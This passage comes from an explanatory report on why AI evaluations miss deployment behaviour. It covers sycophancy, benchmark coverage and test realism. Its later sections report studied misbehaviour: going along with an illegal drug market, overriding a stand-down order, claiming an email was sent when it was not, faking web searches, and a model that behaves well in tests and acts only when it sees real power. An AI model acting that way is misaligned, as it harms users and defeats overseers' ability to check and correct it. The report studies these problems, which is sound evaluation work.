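| ChatGPT | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek | 60.5% | 68.3% |

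These figures combine all four measures, which hides some larger differences. DeepSeek's moral sycophancy, for example, was 43.0% in the app and 82.3% through the API.

Klem and Peters also report the differences as odds ratios. The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For DeepSeek's moral sycophancy, the odds are 0.430 / 0.570 = 0.75 in the app and 0.823 / 0.177 = 4.65 through the API. Dividing the first number by the second gives an odds ratio of about 0.16. A ratio above 1 means more sycophancy in the app.

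The highest ratio was 7.56, for ChatGPT's tendency to accept the user's framing. The rate was 29.9 percentage points higher in the app; the ratio doesn't mean that the app did this 7.56 times as often.

Random variation probably doesn't explain the main differences. Klem and Peters ran every prompt three times in the apps, and 15 of their 16 comparisons led to the same conclusion in each run. The study covers only one kind of conversation, though, and a gentle reply to someone in distress may be appropriate rather than sycophantic.

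The cause is also unclear. Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's reversal may partly reflect a greater emphasis on social harmony in China, where the company is based. But DeepSeek provides both the API and the app, so its cultural setting alone can't explain why the two differ.

Because of the reversal, a reviewer can't correct for access mode by adding a fixed amount to every API result. Klem and Peters mention an earlier comparison by Kirgis and colleagues, who held longer conversations with two OpenAI models. GPT-4o praised users more through the API than in the app, while GPT-5 behaved about the same in both. A reviewer could therefore notice that the API and the app differ but still be wrong about the direction.

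Klem and Peters attribute the popularity of APIs to scale and experimental control. Testing an app automatically means automating a web browser, which bot detection or a redesigned page can interrupt. Many of the 113 studies may have used APIs because the researchers knew about the gap but found testing the app impractical, or at least inconvenient. Other researchers may have assumed that the API and the app gave the same answers. The 96% figure doesn't show how many studies fall into each group. Klem and Peters have released their browser tool, which should make difficulty a weaker reason for not testing apps in future.

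### A dispute over voting answers

Access mode also became a point of public dispute shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on tests of seven chatbots conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers to questions about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers to voting questions was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

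Anthropic responded that the testers had done part of their research through an API, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and the web interface and found them similar.

Anthropic is right that the test conditions differed from those in the app, but that doesn't show that people using the app received better answers. The nonprofit's reply is stronger because it addresses the results directly, but NPR gives no figures for the nonprofit's comparison and doesn't say whether the nonprofit made it before or after hearing the objection. Klem and Peters studied sycophancy rather than factual accuracy, and the difference they found varied by model, so their results can't settle the question either. Publishing the paired answers would help more than further argument about APIs in general.

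The nonprofit clearly knew about this gap, and so did others who test chatbots on elections. In an earlier test, in January 2024, more than 40 election officials and other experts judged five models' answers to 26 questions. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a majority of the raters found 51% of the answers inaccurate. The organisers used APIs to send each prompt to all five models at once, and listed the use of APIs as a limitation.

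A Meta spokesperson said that using APIs made the analysis "meaningless". Meta had submitted the same prompts to its consumer product, Meta AI, and most responses directed users to official sources. Anthropic said that its pop-up for election questions, announced after the test, would not appear through the API.

Proof News reasonably defended its use of the APIs by saying that voters may use these models without knowing it, through apps that other companies build on the APIs. If so, the API is a form of deployment too, and the size of the gap depends on which voters the test is supposed to represent. API results might be quite close to what a voter would see in a small company's app but a poor guide to what they would see in Meta AI. The organisers had seen the gap and disclosed it, but they accepted it because the APIs made it convenient to compare five models at once.

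### What published benchmarks contain

In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) examined 18,707 consumer health queries from six public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. GPT-5.2 labeled the queries by topic, purpose and other features. Two physicians checked a sample of 80 and considered the labels reasonable 97% of the time.

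| Purpose | Share of benchmark queries | Share of US office visits to physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic condition | 5.5% | 39% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% | 23% |
| Checking new symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

Queries about suicidal ideation and self-harm together made up less than 0.7% of the total. Of the 73 about suicidal ideation, 62 came from posts on an online medical forum. Only nine came from the newer benchmarks, which use simulated conversations or data from fitness trackers. The benchmarks therefore had very few such queries in the kind of conversation a chatbot would have. Few queries included laboratory results (5.2%) or text copied directly from medical records (0.6%).

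Visits to a doctor are an imperfect standard for this comparison. Someone with diabetes might discuss insulin with a doctor and ask a chatbot about a rash, so a benchmark that matched office visits could still misrepresent what people ask chatbots. The small share of queries about suicide might even be close to how often people ask chatbots about it, but 73 queries spread over several benchmarks are too few to provide much evidence about a situation in which a bad answer could be fatal.

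Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that the benchmarks provide no evidence about the underrepresented topics, and say they haven't shown that models perform worse on them. The claim of no evidence is slightly too strong for chronic care, where 5.5% still amounts to 1,037 queries, but it is close to right for suicidal crises in conversation.

The benchmarks' builders could easily have missed the shortage of chronic care. They took many of their queries from search engines and forums, and nobody could tell from a single query that chronic care's share was 5.5% rather than 39%. Someone would have to count the chronic care queries and compare their share with an outside figure. Omission neglect, the tendency to overlook missing information, would make builders less likely to check.

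It is much less likely that nobody thought to test answers about suicide. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a faulty release, mentions that the company already tested its models' answers on suicide and health before launch. At least one developer was therefore privately testing something the public benchmarks lacked. Benchmark builders may also have had ethical reasons to leave out messages from people in crisis. An audit of public tests can reveal gaps in the public evidence, but not what developers have overlooked.

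### How many benchmarks use real tasks?

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query for a user's request. Another 32.3% used partly real tasks, such as carrying out real people's shopping requests on a mock website.

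Constructed tasks were more common, appearing in 40.7% of the benchmarks, and 28.5% used nothing else. In one benchmark, models had to read fictional conversations and work out what each participant believed. Such a task can be a sensible way to isolate an ability, but predicting behaviour in deployment from it takes more work. Only 31.2% of the articles compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 53.4% presented evidence that it measured what it was meant to measure.

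These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference, and its coverage ends before the recent growth in tests of agents.

Many of the benchmarks' designers must have known that their tasks were unrealistic, since anyone who writes a multiple-choice question about medicine knows that real patients don't provide a list of possible answers. Bean and colleagues note that multiple-choice answers are easy to score but rarely reflect real use, while free-text answers are more realistic but cost more to evaluate. This suggests that designers often knew about the gap but considered it unimportant or too expensive to close, although we can't tell which from an article that doesn't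 discuss realism.

Designers who reuse old material inherit choices they didn't make, and may never notice the gaps that result. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all of the tasks came from datasets that were easy to obtain, and another 27.0% relied partly on such datasets. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so success on a benchmark built from the exam is weak evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers.

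The designer's usual advantage in naming gaps therefore shrinks when someone else made the choices years earlier and for a different purpose.

### When members of the public use the model

Andrew Bean also led a University of Oxford study of people using chatbots for medical decisions, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine*. The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, read descriptions of everyday medical situations, such as a persistent headache, and imagined that they were the patient. They then chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

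The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use any method they normally would at home. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models and had GPT-4o play the patient in another set of conversations.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
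| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and they did worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming conditions successfully were 1.76 times theirs.

Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate when given the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the person's first message left out important details. People also failed to use many of the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and people had trouble telling which ones to accept.

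Neither of the usual tests predicted these results. The researchers took 236 questions on the same conditions from a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. Models sometimes scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using the models succeeded in the matching scenario.

The simulated patients did better than the real people on average, and their success at naming conditions was unrelated to which scenarios real people found difficult. They were also too consistent, choosing the right course of action either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. As with the simulated customers described earlier, an evaluator could not have noticed this from a single transcript.

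Evaluators who relied on exam questions had some warning of this gap. Doctors ask questions partly because they know patients often can't tell which symptoms matter. Bean and colleagues also cite earlier work in which physicians did only slightly better with a model's help than without it, and worse than the model alone. The evaluators therefore probably discounted the gap or didn't realise how large it was.

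Cost is a weak explanation for leaving the public out of such tests. The researchers paid each of the 1,298 participants £2.25, about £2,900 in total. The full cost was higher, since seven doctors helped prepare the scenarios and the researchers built and ran the study, but it would still be small for a company with millions of users.

The delay between testing and publication is a better explanation. Collecting the responses took nearly eight weeks in 2024, and the article appeared in February 2026, when all three models were old. Newer models may ask better questions or explain their advice more clearly. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether real users would benefit.

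Their own study also has gaps. Participants read about symptoms and did not have to make a decision while frightened or in pain. The researchers accepted this gap to limit the risk to participants. They also used their own chat page, connected to the models through APIs, so the results may differ from what people would get in the consumer apps.

Real users can also change the outcome by persisting. NPR reporters asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York, posing as voters with different political views. All five declined at first. The reporters then said they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list, and within two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini had provided one. A test that ended after the first reply would have recorded five refusals. In the health benchmarks that Rajkomar and colleagues examined, 91.9% of queries were single questions with no follow-up.

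### Testers who sensed a problem

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and began to withdraw it the following Monday.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update's skills and behaviour had generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of real users received the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who talked to the model reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

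OpenAI decided not to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, and later called this the wrong decision. This is the clearest case here of a developer discounting a gap between what the tests measured and how the model behaved. It also resembles the difference between detecting something and naming it in psychology experiments. The testers could tell that something had changed, but "slightly off" is much easier to discount than a specific warning that the model will encourage impulsive decisions.

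The decision may look worse in hindsight than it did at the time. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so we can't tell how informative this warning was. If testers said something similar before most releases, the managers had some reason to give it little weight.

OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems. In its account, the company does not mention cost as a reason for the omission.

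The A/B test's failure is surprising because the test had few of the usual gaps. Real people used the real product for their own purposes, so neither a simulated user nor an artificial task could explain it. But the test relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings and how much people used the model, and people often like agreement. It also favoured immediate reactions, so it could miss someone who enjoyed a flattering answer but regretted acting on it a month later. OpenAI's first account, which a user reproduced on the company's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says that the update relied too heavily on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

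Evaluators do seem to have largely missed another part of the problem. OpenAI says that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. The tests may have been reasonably well suited to how people used ChatGPT before this change.

### Gaps that opened after the test

Some gaps don't yet exist when reviewers do their work. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the infrastructure that runs Claude, which made some of its answers worse in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally inserted stray characters, such as Thai words in a reply to an English question. The third sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

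The models themselves had not changed, so a reviewer who compared the test with deployment in July could not have listed any of these differences. An engineer reviewing the later infrastructure changes might have had a better chance of spotting them.

The routing fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change to how the company distributed requests among its servers then made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of people affected is higher than the share of requests because each person sends many messages.

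Anthropic says its evaluations didn't capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A simple calculation shows why noise matters. Suppose a misrouted request is 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. If 0.8% of requests go astray, the average success rate falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points. A test with 1,000 tasks and a success rate of 75% has a standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, of

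√(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000) = 0.014, or 1.4 points.

The drop would be far too small to see. Even if 16% of requests were affected, the drop would be 3.2 points, which such a test might barely detect if its requests went through the same faulty routing as everyone else's.

Users noticed before the evaluators did. They began to complain in early August, but Anthropic had trouble telling the complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback and didn't investigate until later that month. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them to the routine change it had made that day.

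Anthropic had not seen the faults, but it had chosen to accept one of the obstacles to finding them. Its privacy rules limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce. Reading more private conversations would have made the engineers' work easier, so the remaining gap was due to privacy rather than money.

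Anthropic plans to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, which suggests that it could have closed another part of the gap earlier. Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether anyone had proposed this before, so we can't tell whether it had discounted the idea or never considered it.

Developers also change their products deliberately. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a study of how AI services answer voters' questions. Around 2 February 2026, during the study, Google AI began to replace written summaries with lists of links, more often for election questions than for some other topics. The researchers noticed because they were still collecting answers. If they had stopped in January, their results could have been accurate for the product they tested but out of date for voters in February.

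## Are the gaps people notice the ones that change results?

Evaluators can notice gaps that make no difference to a test's result and miss gaps that change it a great deal. In the firm's simulated repository, a file dated 2031 looks wrong to any careful reader, but the coding assistant may fix the bug just as well with the file there. If the test server gives the assistant more time than the real product does, the transcript looks normal, but the assistant may pass tasks that it would fail in deployment.

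Indirect evidence suggests that how easily people notice a gap is a poor guide to how much it changes the results. Nobody appears to have asked human reviewers to list the gaps in an AI test and then measured how much each one changed the results. The closest studies either measured effects on AI models, mostly with model judges in place of people, or looked at how people use other kinds of simulation.

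### From a visible difference to a wrong verdict

Engineers who test self-driving cars depend on simulators, because road tests alone would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show that a car causes no more deaths than human drivers do. They call the difference between simulated and real driving the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) maps 235 studies that measure this gap or try to reduce it.

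A difference between the simulator and the road matters to a test only if it changes how the car behaves and that change alters the test result. Lambertenghi and colleagues treat these as two causal links that each need separate evidence. They show a frame from a real camera beside a comparable simulated one, in which the image quality, vehicle, road markings and other road users all look different. Anyone can see these differences, but the images don't show whether any of them affects the driving.

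Better images in a simulator may not change how the car behaves, but a small timing error can change the test result if the car is close to a braking threshold. Suppose a simulator leaves out a tenth of a second of processing delay. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 1.4 metres in that time, so a car that stops one metre short of a pedestrian in the simulator would hit the pedestrian on the road. Someone watching the simulation would see nothing wrong.

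Research on the reality gap has concentrated on the first part of this chain. Of the 235 studies, 107 compared sensor data or what the car perceives, 96 compared the car's behaviour or path, and only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. Three studies used all four main types of measure (the fourth is vehicle dynamics), but even they may not have traced a difference through to a verdict. Among the 179 studies that tried to reduce the gap, 41 generated or altered images and other content to make it more realistic, while two modelled delays in the car's computing. Images are easier to compare than crashes, and these counts show what researchers chose to study rather than which gaps matter most.

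The mapping also separates two kinds of wrong verdict. A simulator that is easier than reality produces false confidence, and a harder one produces false alarms. The firm's tidy repository could cause false confidence. A badly simulated error message that confuses the assistant could cause a false alarm, and reviewers would probably spot the bad message sooner than the tidy repository because they tend to look into failures.

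### Why realistic simulations are persuasive

People also overrate realism when they choose tools for themselves. *Naive Realism* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) describes experiments for the US Navy on displays that track ships and aircraft. Users preferred small, lifelike three-dimensional pictures of each craft to the usual abstract symbols and expected to do better with them, but they identified the craft better from the symbols. Many real aircraft look alike, whereas military symbols are designed to be easy to tell apart.

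In another experiment, users had to keep track of changes on a busy display. One tool listed the important changes in a table, which improved response times by as much as 80% and reduced missed changes to zero. A second tool replayed recent events at high speed, much as they had happened. People who used the replay did worse than people with no tool, because they missed new changes while they watched old ones. Many participants and some of the researchers' colleagues had expected it to help. *Naïve Realism* (2011), a follow-up article, reports that greater realism has often impaired performance in evaluations of visual displays.

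Smallman and St. John blame the mistaken beliefs that seeing is easy, accurate and complete. A reviewer who reads a lifelike transcript may similarly assume they have taken in everything important. But the Navy experiments measured how well people used a display, not how well they judged whether a simulation was a fair test.

In medical training, making a simulator more realistic seems to improve learning very little. Some realistic patient simulators cost close to six figures. Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012), in *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning*, found 24 studies that compared realistic simulators with much simpler models for teaching students to listen to the heart and lungs, perform surgical techniques or manage emergencies such as a cardiac arrest. Both kinds worked better than no training, but nearly all of the studies found no significant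 advantage for the more realistic kind, and the average differences were only 1% to 2%. *Fidelity in simulation-based training in diverse professions* similarly concludes that more fidelity does not always help people in other occupations transfer their skills to the job.

One explanation is that fidelity has two meanings. Surface fidelity is how much a simulation looks like the real thing, and functional fidelity is how closely it responds like the real thing in the ways that matter for the task. A rubber tube looks nothing like a vein, but it may be good enough for needle practice if it resists the needle as a vein does. If the firm's repository had convincing file names and comments but a build system that reported success whatever the assistant did, it would have high surface fidelity and low functional fidelity.

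Unlike a medical student, who knows that the plastic patient is plastic and practises anyway, an AI model that recognises a test may behave differently because of it. A cosmetic flaw can therefore change the test's results, but whether it does has to be measured.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the most direct measurement so far, tested how well a simulation forecasts what a model will do after its release.

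The researchers start with conversations that ChatGPT users had with an earlier model and remove identifying information. They pick user messages at random, cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false statements about tool use. The share of replies showing each kind is their forecast for the new model. After the release, they run the same checks on real conversations with it.

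The users and their requests are real, so the simulated conversations contain few signs of a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.38% of the real ones and 5.12% of the simulated ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of sessions from each group of conventional evaluations as tests, mostly because of obvious formatting such as exam-style questions.

In the main trial, the researchers compared a forecast for GPT-5.4 with about 700,000 real conversations from March 2026. They had improved the simulation after the model's release, but finalized the new forecasts before they looked at the outcomes. The table shows rates for five of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

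| Misbehaviour | Earlier model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Facts the model's own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was about 21 times too low, whereas assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

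Assuming that each rate would stay the same as the earlier model's was a hard baseline to beat. The simulation came closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better (p = 0.66, so chance could easily produce such a result). It did well where behaviour had changed a lot, coming closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. It came closer in only three of the other nine, where rates changed less and a forecast of no change was therefore hard to improve on.

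Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation's forecasts with those from a conventional test built from difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The simulation's forecasts were more accurate in six of the nine categories the test covers. The advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat it as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. Over three releases, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the conventional test. The simulation therefore seems good at predicting the direction of large changes, but its individual figures can be badly wrong.

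### Where the largest errors came from

A forecast like this can go wrong in two ways. The old conversations may not represent what people ask the new model, or the setup that produces the simulated replies may differ from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in conversations from its own deployment. This gives three rates for each kind of misbehaviour:

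- F, the forecast, from GPT-5.4's simulated replies in conversations with GPT-5.2
- R, the rate in GPT-5.4's simulated replies in conversations with GPT-5.4
- A, the actual rate in deployment

The total error is then the product of two parts:

A / F = (A / R) × (R / F)

R and A involve the same model and the same period of use, so A / R measures the effect of the simulated environment. R and F involve the same model and environment, so R / F measures the effect of the older conversations. If A is 30, R is 10 and F is 5, the environment contributes a factor of 3 and the conversations a factor of 2, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 6. The two effects can also partly cancel, if one makes the forecast too low and the other makes it too high.

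The environment caused most of the largest errors, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. They estimate that the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the environment. For calculator hacking, the total error was a factor of 35.2 / 1.7 = 20.7. If the older conversations contributed a factor of 2.5 at most, the environment contributed a factor of at least 20.7 / 2.5, or about 8.

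Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software that generated the simulated replies, which was not the software that ChatGPT used. They have since fixed this. A person reading the transcripts would have had almost no chance of finding it. Even at the actual rate, a reader would have to get through about 2,800 replies to expect one case of calculator hacking, and many times that number to notice that the simulation produced too few. (GPT-5.2's near-equal rates for real and simulated conversations point the same way, although they come from a different model's replies.)

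A much more noticeable gap affected the forecasts less. The researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, the public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with the much older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A reviewer would easily notice that these conversations are out of date. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. An average can't be compared directly with the worst single error, but the result suggests that old, unrepresentative conversations can still be informative if the rest of the setup is sound.

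Differences in access mode are also hard to see in a single reply, even though they changed how much some models flattered users in Klem and Peters's study. A reviewer learns more about gaps like these by checking how the replies were produced than by reading them.

### When realism changes which misbehaviour appears

Some visible flaws do affect results. In their study comparing simulated coding sessions with real ones, Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried to make Petri's simulations more realistic in 149 scenarios designed to bring out misbehaviour. The simulating model wrote four drafts of each move. A copy of the model under test criticised the drafts, the simulating model revised them, and the copy chose the one that looked most like real use.

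The realism win rate rose for all four models tested, for example from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Model judges also scored how concerning each model's behaviour was. These scores rose for Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5, so no single correction for unrealistic tests would have worked for all four.

The simulations had changed in much the same way for each model. Harmful requests became less blunt and built up more gradually, the simulated users applied less pressure, and the sessions grew longer. To find out why the models responded differently, Ahlqvist and colleagues read the transcripts with the largest changes in score, and found three patterns:

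- **Going along with a request that looks legitimate.** In one scenario, the model is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. When the system prompt said so openly and the user simply asked for drugs, Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. When the market read like an ordinary online shop, it searched and returned a ranked list of sellers, and only objected a turn later.
- **Drastic action that nobody requested.** In another, the model monitors emissions at a power station. GPT-5.5 found falsified figures, alerted the regulator, and later overrode an order to stand down. In the more realistic version, nobody gave such an order, emissions were within the permitted limit and the manager was available. GPT-5.5 raised one authorised alert and left the rest to management.
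- **Misreporting in long sessions.** Opus 4.8 told a director that a notice had gone to two people, although it had no email tool and had only written a file.

GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour came largely from the second pattern, which it had less reason to show in the realistic sessions. The first pattern appeared strongly in 19 Sonnet 4.6 transcripts, up from 4, and the third appeared strongly in 14 Opus 4.8 transcripts, up from 5.

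These results have two weaknesses. The realistic sessions sometimes drifted from what the scenario was meant to test, especially with GPT-5.5. Its scores fell about as much in sessions that stayed on topic, so drift probably doesn't explain the whole decline. The scores for concerning behaviour also come from model judges that nobody had checked against human ratings.

Kissane and colleagues, by contrast, made their coding sessions much more convincing to a model judge but found no significant change in how often the model being evaluated cheated to pass its tests. Their more realistic scenarios still contained the impossible test that tempted it to cheat. Ahlqvist and colleagues' method could also rewrite the temptation. In the power station scenario, the realistic version removed the stand-down order and the emergency as well as the artificial tone. The two findings are compatible if models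 respond more to opportunity and pressure than to how realistic the setting looks.

Two other results fit this explanation. When Ahlqvist and colleagues ran models inside the real coding product without the extra drafting, which mainly changed the surroundings, scores for concerning behaviour moved only slightly for most models. The largest change was for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 0.31 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also cite Lindner and colleagues, who found that Gemini agents' measured sabotage fell almost to zero when the environments became more realistic and contained fewer nudges to misbehave. The reduction in nudges may explain more of that fall than the added realism does.

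Other explanations remain possible. Cheating on tests is one narrow behaviour, and it may depend less on evaluation awareness than flattery or misuse does. A modest effect can also fail to reach statistical significance. An experiment that varied only the surface and kept every request and temptation the same would help settle the question. Kissane and colleagues' study comes closest, but their judge mentioned artificial pressure less often in the realistic versions, so the scenarios didn't stay entirely the same.

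A reviewer at the firm who says the user's messages in a transcript are too neat may be describing a flaw with little effect, while one who says no real user would push this hard has identified something that could be causing the misbehaviour.

### The gap that realism can't remove

A test has to be safe to run, but a useful deployment gives the model some power to cause harm. This difference, which safety researchers call the safe-to-dangerous shift, remains however lifelike the test becomes.

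The argument is most worrying for a model that is disposed to misbehave and to wait for an opportunity. Such a model doesn't need to classify every situation correctly, because it can behave well whenever it is in doubt and misbehave only when it sees something that could not have appeared in a test, such as proof that it controls a real payment system. Convincing simulations of ordinary work would not reveal what it does at that moment, however many the evaluators ran. Letting it act on live systems during the test would not solve the problem because, as Williams and colleagues point out, the leak or damage that the evaluators wanted to forecast could then happen in the test.

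Measuring how well the model recognises tests has the same problem. Evaluators can build a "fake deployment" and see whether the model behaves differently in it, but the fake deployment also has to be safe, so a capable model could correctly treat it as another test.

The best reply is that the model may not be able to detect a real difference. A simulated database can return the same confirmation after a deletion as a real one. The model needs a clue that accompanies the absence of danger, and evaluators can look for such clues and remove them. In OpenAI's work on coding sessions, Williams and colleagues had a model imitate the tool results in about 120,000 sessions in which staff had used the company's coding agent. The imitations became much more convincing when the model could consult the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool results and read-only versions of network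 services. With this access, a model judge picked the simulated ending over the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%.

Evaluators might also estimate an upper limit on the model's ability to tell tests from deployment. They could build two test environments that are easier to tell apart than a real test and a real deployment. If the model tries its best and still can't distinguish them, it should also fail to distinguish a real test from deployment. But evaluators would have to show that the first task is easier, and one overlooked clue could make the real distinction trivial, for instance if every test used dates in the past and the model were still in use a year later. The model might also hide its ability to tell the two test environments apart.

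The reply is fairly convincing for today's ordinary coding work, where a capable judge already mistakes the simulated tools for real ones. It is weaker for rare situations in which a model could do great harm, because evaluators have few real examples to copy. The argument itself applies mainly to deliberate deception. Calculator hacking, for example, doesn't require the model to plan to behave well in tests, so a safe simulation can in principle measure it accurately.

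The firm's test has no live service for the assistant to take down, and reviewers can identify this gap without reading any transcripts. But they can't directly measure how much it changes the assistant's behaviour until someone gives the assistant a service it could really break.

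## Which review procedures bring more gaps to light?

The experimenters warned the students with the pruned fault trees that some causes might be missing, and the students still gave those causes too little weight. A general reminder to look for gaps therefore probably won't help reviewers much. Procedures that change what reviewers see or the order in which they work may do better.

| Procedure | Failure it targets | Who took part in the main studies |
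|---|---|---|
| A table with columns for test and deployment | Overlooking what the test leaves out | Students judging bicycles and cars |
| Closely matched pairs | Sensing a difference without being able to name it | Students examining skeletons, and online participants reading short passages |
| Separate lists | Depending on what one person happens to notice | Evaluators looking for problems in software |
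| Imagined failure | Expecting things to go well | People explaining events or criticising a plan |
| Blind review in balanced order | Judging by labels or position | Model judges, and a few people reading AI transcripts |
| Automated comparison | Missing patterns that no single transcript shows | Language models comparing collections of text |

Nobody appears to have tested any of these procedures by comparing how many gaps people find in an AI evaluation with and without it. Researchers have used matched pairs and blind review with people reading AI transcripts, but they measured only how people judged the transcripts, not whether the procedures helped them find gaps.

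### A column for the test and a column for deployment

The reviewers draw a table with one row for each feature of deployment that could affect how the system behaves. They describe the test in one column and deployment in the other, and leave no cell blank. If the test lacks a feature, they write "none". If nobody knows, they write "unknown" and find someone to ask. Part of the table for the firm's coding assistant might look like this:

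| Feature | Test | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves an edit | The script that asked for it | A colleague of the engineer who asked for it |
| Other assistants changing the same files | None | Several, sometimes at the same moment |
| What a bad edit can take down | Nothing | A live service |
| Standing instructions to the model | The testers' own | Unknown, so ask the vendor |

The test omits the live service and the other assistants. Writing "none" or "nothing" for these gives them a counterpart in the test, which should make them alignable differences and therefore easier to state. This is an inference from structural alignment theory, which nobody seems to have tested with tables like this one.

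There is better evidence that people judge an incomplete description more cautiously after considering a full list of what matters. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) gave 98 business students a description of three good features of a car. Before judging the car, each student divided 100 percentage points of importance among a list of features and a category for "all other attributes". Some students' lists had only the three described features, while the others' had nine, including those three.

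Students with the short list gave the three features 80.8% of the importance, leaving 19.2% for everything else. Students with the full list gave the same features 34.7%, which suggests that everything else deserved about 65%. They also rated the car about 1.3 points lower on a nine-point scale and considered the description less sufficient, though they were not reliably less confident. Kardes, Posavac and colleagues (2006), in *Debiasing omission neglect*, likewise found that people became more sensitive to omissions if they rated both the described and the missing attributes before evaluating a product.

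These results only partly support the table. The researchers measured how people judged a product, not how many omissions those people found. In the car experiment, the researchers also supplied the full list, whereas the firm's reviewers would have to write their own.

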